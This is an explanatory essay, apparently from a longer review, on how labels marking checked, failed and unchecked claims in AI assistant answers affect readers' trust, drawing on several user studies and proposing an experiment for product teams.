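Google appears to have dropped the feature. In a September 2024 update for business customers, Google linked to a help article called "Double-check responses from Gemini Apps" (Google, 2024). It has since renamed the article "View related sources from Gemini Apps", and the text now describes links but no colors. The index of Gemini help articles lists no article on the button, although one section is still called "Double-check, modify, or share responses & more".

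Without the button, the colors can no longer draw readers away from the unhighlighted claims, but readers also lose the orange warnings. If a search would have contradicted the pump's stated lifetime, readers no longer see a highlight prompting them to check that sentence.

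## Interface designs that show what has not been checked

Products could make the status of unlabeled claims clearer in several ways. In an experiment on sharing headlines, labeling the items that passed a check as well as those that failed removed the extra trust in unlabeled items. No other design has done this in an experiment. For AI answers, most of these designs are supported only by argument or by experiments in which every claim was checked.

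| Design | Tested on unlabeled or unchecked items? |
|---|---|
| Label both passes and failures | Yes, for sharing headlines |
| Label the rest "not checked" | Only "unsure" verdicts on headlines |
| State the coverage | No |
| Explain the labeling policy | Not compared with giving no explanation |
| Remove or rewrite failed claims | Only with every known error removed |
| Show evidence for each claim | Shown with unsupported claims, but belief in them not measured |
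| Ask readers to check unlabeled claims | No |

### Labels for both passes and failures

If the heat pump answer marks the four claims that passed the check and puts a warning on the one that failed, a missing label on the other five means only that nobody checked them. In Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment, this design made people less willing to share unlabeled headlines than people in the control group were. A missing label is also neutral only if the checker is equally likely to examine true and false claims.

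Readers may wonder why an AI answer still includes a claim that failed a check, since the assistant wrote the claim itself. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) cites a study in which participants were confused about "why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes".

Some developers may prefer to score everything. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared coloring every phrase of an answer, from red for inaccurate to green for accurate, with coloring only the low-scoring phrases. In each of two experiments, 104 IBM employees saw the plain answer first and then the colored versions. In the first experiment, trust in the AI rose on a seven-point scale from 2.63 to 3.31 with every phrase colored and to 3.22 with only the low-scoring ones colored. In the second, it rose from 2.75 to 3.67 and 3.38, respectively. The difference between the two designs wasn't significant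 in either experiment, but participants preferred having every phrase colored.

These ratings don't show whether full coloring helps people find errors, because participants never had to find any. Every phrase had a score, so there was also no unchecked text. The answer in the first experiment was about half wrong, yet people trusted the AI more once the colors showed its mistakes.

Do and colleagues think the colors helped people adjust their trust. Participants who had initially rated the answer as accurate lost trust, and the others gained it. But the first group had only 17 people in one experiment and 13 in the other, and people selected for high ratings tend to give lower ones the next time, even without the colors.

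### A "not checked" label

The words "not checked" are for readers who wouldn't infer this from a missing label, including people who assume that unlabeled text has passed and people who skim and don't notice that a label is missing. Readers who know that both passes and failures get labels can already tell that unlabeled text hasn't been checked.

The closest evidence comes from a study of an AI fact-checker whose results were often inconclusive. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 20 true and 20 false political headlines. Some participants saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under every headline, and a control group saw none. The fact-checks rated 18 of the false headlines as false and were inconclusive on the other two. They rated three of the true headlines as true and four as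 false, and were inconclusive on the other 13.

Compared with the control group, people who saw the AI's fact-checks were 9 percentage points more likely to believe the two false headlines with an "unsure" verdict (95% confidence interval 2 to 16). They were also 13 points less likely to believe the true headlines that the model had called false. Overall, the AI's fact-checks didn't significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by humans improved this by 18 points.

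There are reasons to doubt that the 9-point rise is a serious problem for "not checked" labels. Only two of the 15 headlines with an "unsure" verdict were false, so the cause may be something particular to those two or to the text underneath them. The model's unsure replies often began with words like "It is possible that", which may have made a strange story sound more plausible. Because the other 13 headlines were true, a reader who knew the model's record on these headlines should have raised their belief in any of the 15 from 50% to 87%. But the participants didn't know it, and DeVerna and colleagues report no such rise for the 13 true headlines.

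A later reanalysis, *Beyond AI advice* (2026), puts the model's accuracy at 52%, counting every "unsure" verdict as a mistake, as the original researchers did. That scoring is reasonable for a fact-checker that has to choose between true and false, but for readers, "unsure" was a fairly good sign that a headline was true.

"Unsure" also means a checker looked and couldn't decide, while "not checked" means nobody looked. If the assistant searched for the heat pump's lifetime and found nothing, that is some evidence against the figure, and "no source found" would be a more useful label. An opinion such as "heat pumps are worth considering" needs neither label. A product that puts "not checked" on all three kinds of sentence hides differences a careful reader would want to know.

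More detailed labels help only if the checker uses them correctly. The study *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) gave people an automatic checker for data-driven articles and compared 79 of its verdicts with the researchers' own. The checker returned "unverifiable" once, for a different claim from the one the researchers considered unverifiable. One participant stopped using the checker for the rest of the session after its first wrong verdict.

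Graded verdicts can also be confusing. In an experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), one example reads "False" with a certainty of 31%. Taken literally, that means the claim is probably true, but many readers will notice only the word "False". The "possibly" and "suspected" labels in China's rules are easier to read, although nobody seems to have tested how they affect trust in unlabeled images.

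### A line stating the coverage

A short line at the top of an answer, such as "5 of 10 claims checked", shows readers how much of the answer has been checked. Without it, they have to guess, and wrong guesses can cause large errors in trust. None of the experiments described here compared answers with and without such a line.

The line can also reveal more than a company intends. If the heat pump answer marks only verified claims, a reader who sees four marks and a count of five checked claims can work out that one of the six unmarked claims failed, but not which one. A company that publishes the count therefore has little reason to leave the failed claim unlabeled.

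Many readers would probably misunderstand a label giving the percentage of an answer that has been checked. When Warren and colleagues showed people an AI answer with a confidence percentage, some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Readers could easily take "50% checked" to mean "50% correct", so a count of claims is probably safer.

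The count depends on how software splits the text into claims. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits scientific papers and AI answers into claims and matches them. On two sets of scientific text, its method for splitting papers found 62% and 88% of the claims in existing lists, though the 62% partly reflects a poor list. If a program misses two of the unchecked claims in the heat pump answer, the line will read "5 of 8 claims checked", and those two claims won't be labeled "not checked".

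PaperTrail's coverage bar shows how many of the relevant claims in the source papers made it into the answer. An answer could score 100% and still add a claim that none of the papers supports, because the bar doesn't measure how much of the answer is supported. Product teams that copy the bar should make clear which of the two their version measures.

### An explanation of the labeling policy

An interface can explain what a missing label means in two short sentences: "We checked some of these claims. No mark means we didn't check."

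Some people still misread a missing label after an explanation, as they did in the experiments with headline stamps and with labels on AI images. Neither experiment had a group that saw the labels without an explanation, so the explanations may still have helped a good deal.

Few people will read an explanation they have to open, as Forstner and colleagues found with image labels. A sentence that is always visible would reach more people at first, though regular users would probably stop reading it.

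### Removing or rewriting claims that fail

If the assistant deletes the claim that failed, nine claims remain in the heat pump answer and eight of them are true. That is 89%, the same as for unlabeled claims under warnings only, and the reader no longer has to deal with the one that failed. But the reader can't tell which of the nine were checked. If the checker is perfect, the four that passed are certain to be true, while each of the other five has only an 80% chance. That difference matters if the reader's decision depends on the pump's lifetime.

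Do and Geyer tested deletion and rewriting with 148 employees of their company. Each participant read four AI-written biographies in which, on average, 43% of the facts were wrong. One group saw the plain text, a second saw the wrong facts highlighted in orange, and a third saw the correct facts highlighted in blue. A fourth group saw "[..]" in place of the wrong facts, and a fifth saw vaguer versions of them, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct and could check Wikipedia.

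| Version | Trust in the AI (out of 5) | Statements judged correctly | Opened the Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Correct facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong facts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Removing the errors or making them vague raised trust significantly compared with the plain text. The extra trust was warranted because human annotators had found the errors in advance and no known error was left. A real checker would miss some errors. If trust rose just as much with half the errors still in the text, part of the rise would be unwarranted, but nobody has tested this.

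The group with blue highlights comes closest to testing how people treat unlabeled claims in an AI answer, because its unhighlighted facts were the wrong ones. Anyone who understood the colors should have rejected them all. But this group judged no more statements correctly than the group with plain text, and the two did not differ significantly in how often they accepted false ones. The experiment gives no sign that people treat a missing mark as a strong warning, though with about 30 people in each group, it could have missed a sizable effect.

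Orange highlights didn't help either. People who saw them opened the Wikipedia page less often and judged fewer statements correctly than people who saw plain text, though neither difference was significant.

Vague claims are less likely to be wrong, but they are also less useful. "A heat pump lasts for many years" doesn't help anyone compare the pump with a new boiler. It is also harder to check than "20 years", so making a claim vaguer can remove the detail that would have let a reader catch a mistake. Do and Geyer checked and edited the vague versions by hand, which a chatbot company couldn't do for every answer.

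### Evidence for each claim

An interface can show the evidence for each claim and let readers judge it, instead of giving a verdict. This makes claims easier to check, and readers can easily spot a claim with no evidence beside it. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, participants preferred source excerpts to bare links because excerpts took less effort to check.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers at NASA. Participants edited AI-written drafts about Mars missions and could ask a chatbot about four papers. PaperTrail showed them which claims in the chatbot's answers matched the papers and which claims in the papers were missing from the answers. A simpler interface let them click on a sentence to see the source passage.

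PaperTrail lowered trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but people edited no more with it than without it. Their final text was 75% similar to the draft with PaperTrail and 73% without, where 100% would mean no edits. Time pressure is one likely reason, since the researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task and the system was slow. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

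The number of edits is a crude measure of reliance because correcting one wrong number hardly changes the score, and leaving a correct paragraph alone counts as relying on the AI. The researchers didn't plant errors, so the result can't show how many mistakes people left in.

Irons and colleagues did plant errors in their experiment, in which people checked claims an AI had drawn from news articles. Each of the three groups had 54 people. The last column below is calculated from the published acceptance and accuracy rates, assuming exactly 30% of the claims were wrong.

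| Shown with each claim | Time per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Trust in the AI's claims (out of 7) | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 4.1 | about 74% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 4.3 | about 81% |
| Explanation by another AI | 25 seconds | 81% | 5.4 | about 41% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed, because people who read the explanations accepted nearly all the correct claims, which made up for the errors they missed. They also trusted the first AI more, but trusted the explanations no more than other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

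Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each claim, but they had instructed that AI to justify the claim, so its explanations weren't independent checks. It still sometimes explained why a false claim was wrong. An AI told to look for mistakes might have helped more. When a claim summarized several parts of the article, people with the paragraphs were somewhat less accurate than people with the full text, though this difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

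Highlighting the evidence for an answer can mislead people even when the interface doesn't label the answer as correct, since an answer can quote every fact accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts in their answers that came from the question. When people had limited time, the highlights made them better at recognizing correct answers but also more likely to accept wrong ones.

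These experiments don't show how much people believe a claim without evidence when it appears beside several with evidence. Irons and colleagues gave each participant the same kind of support for every claim. PaperTrail showed unsupported claims beside supported ones, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured trust in the AI as a whole and edits to the draft, not belief in individual claims.

### Asking readers to check unlabeled claims

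An interface could also pick an unlabeled claim at random and ask the reader to check it, which would send readers to text they would otherwise skip. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed suggested a similar design that would bold the less certain parts of an answer and add the note "bolded parts, please fact-check".

When both passes and failures are labeled, five claims in the heat pump answer remain unlabeled and one of them is false, so checking one at random has a 20% chance of finding the error. Checking helps more over many answers, as readers learn how often unlabeled claims are wrong. If a fifth of them are wrong, ten checks will find two errors on average, but about one reader in nine would find none and might wrongly conclude that unlabeled claims are safe.

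*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of the same name that ranks the most doubtful parts of a long answer and suggests how to check them. Eighteen people had to make exactly five checks on an AI-written text before passing it to a teammate. With U-Lens, they wasted an average of 0.13 checks on text with no error, compared with 1.75 when each sentence had only a low, medium or high support label. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their judgments were correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% without it, but the difference wasn't significant. No study described here tested random checks.

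Thirteen participants said U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct. But six worried about reading in fragments, and one said, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully". A system like this could reserve one of the five checks for a random unmarked claim. Readers would find slightly fewer errors among the marked claims, but they would have a way to notice when the ranking was poor.

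Participants using U-Lens spent an average of 2.65 minutes on each check, and few people would spend that long after every question to a chatbot. People who do check may still miss errors in the AI's sources. Seymour and colleagues found that people checking Copilot's answers often turned to the same sources it had used.

### Clutter, fatigue and what companies gain

Designs that show more also give people more to read. The NASA researchers rated PaperTrail less usable than the simpler interface (4.48 against 5.05), and one called it "cluttered" on a small laptop. In the second experiment by Do and colleagues, putting a score on every term made answers harder to check than plain text. One answer had 39 marked terms. Eight of the 18 people who used U-Lens said its explanations were too long or repetitive.

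Companies could show full details only where people want them. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions and 42% for role-play and games. They could also put the details behind a button, but many people won't press it. When DeVerna and colleagues made the AI's fact-checks optional, about half of the participants opened nearly all of them, and the rest opened only seven or eight out of 40.

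Label fatigue, in which people stop noticing labels they see all the time, could weaken any of these designs. Most of the experiments lasted a single session, which is too short to measure it. The "not checked" label is especially at risk, because it would appear on most sentences when few have been checked.

Companies also have a reason to prefer marks that raise trust. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) recommends reference numbers or graded highlights for sources partly because they increased trust. Do and Geyer warn that showing an AI's uncertainty can reduce trust and drive users away. PaperTrail made people more cautious and was less pleasant to use, so a company that judged designs by satisfaction would probably reject it. Google's plan to attach credentials to every Pixel 10 photo is easier to justify commercially, since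 each credential makes Google's own product look more reliable.

Companies also have some commercial reason to be candid. Participants interviewed by Warren and colleagues said a low-confidence label would make a wrong answer easier to forgive. But they reacted strongly to the idea of a wrong answer labeled "high confidence", and one said, "I would probably not use AI again". If people feel the same about verification marks, a company that shows too many of them could lose users when the marks turn out to be wrong.

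### A test for product teams

A company with an AI assistant could measure these effects by showing the same answers to three randomly chosen groups. Suppose each person reads eight answers with ten claims each, 16 of the 80 claims are false, and a simulated checker examines half the claims. The checker wrongly approves half of the false claims it examines, so that the labeled claims include enough errors.

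| Claims | No-label group | Partial-label group | Full-status group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 true and 4 false, examined and approved | No label | "Verified" | "Verified" |
| 4 false, examined and rejected | No label | No label | "Failed check" |
| 32 true and 8 false, not examined | No label | No label | "Not checked" |

The most important comparison is between the groups' average belief in the 40 claims that nobody examined. The spillover effect is the partial-label group's average minus the no-label group's, and the full-status group shows how much clearer labels change that effect. The team should also vary which claims the checker examines, so that the unexamined ones aren't less believable to begin with.

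How much people should believe a claim differs between groups. With no labels, a claim has an 80% chance of being true. In the partial-label group, 32 of the 44 unlabeled claims are true, or 73%. In the full-status group, claims marked "not checked" again have an 80% chance of being true. If belief in the unchecked claims doesn't fall at all in the partial-label group, people are ignoring information they should use.

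The team should report at least these results for each group:

- belief in the unexamined claims, separately for true and false ones
- the share of planted errors people miss, separately for approved, rejected and unexamined claims
- the share of true claims they reject
- which claims they check, and how long they spend on each
- what they think a missing label or "not checked" means

People should look for errors first and rate individual claims afterwards, because rating every claim makes them look at each one, which would hide any tendency to skip the unlabeled ones. They should also have access to sources and a realistic time limit, since the NASA researchers' behavior seems to have depended heavily on time.

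The groups need to be large because the spillovers on belief in the headline and image experiments were only one or two points out of 100. If people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a two-point spillover with 80% probability would take almost 900 people per group, while detecting a five-point spillover would take about 140.

Average trust is a poor way to choose between the designs. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the AI explanations produced the highest trust and the most missed errors. PaperTrail lowered trust without clearly changing what people did. A full-status display might lower average trust because it shows readers four errors they would otherwise have overlooked. If people using it also miss fewer errors among the unexamined claims and don't reject more true ones, it is the better design despite the lower trust.
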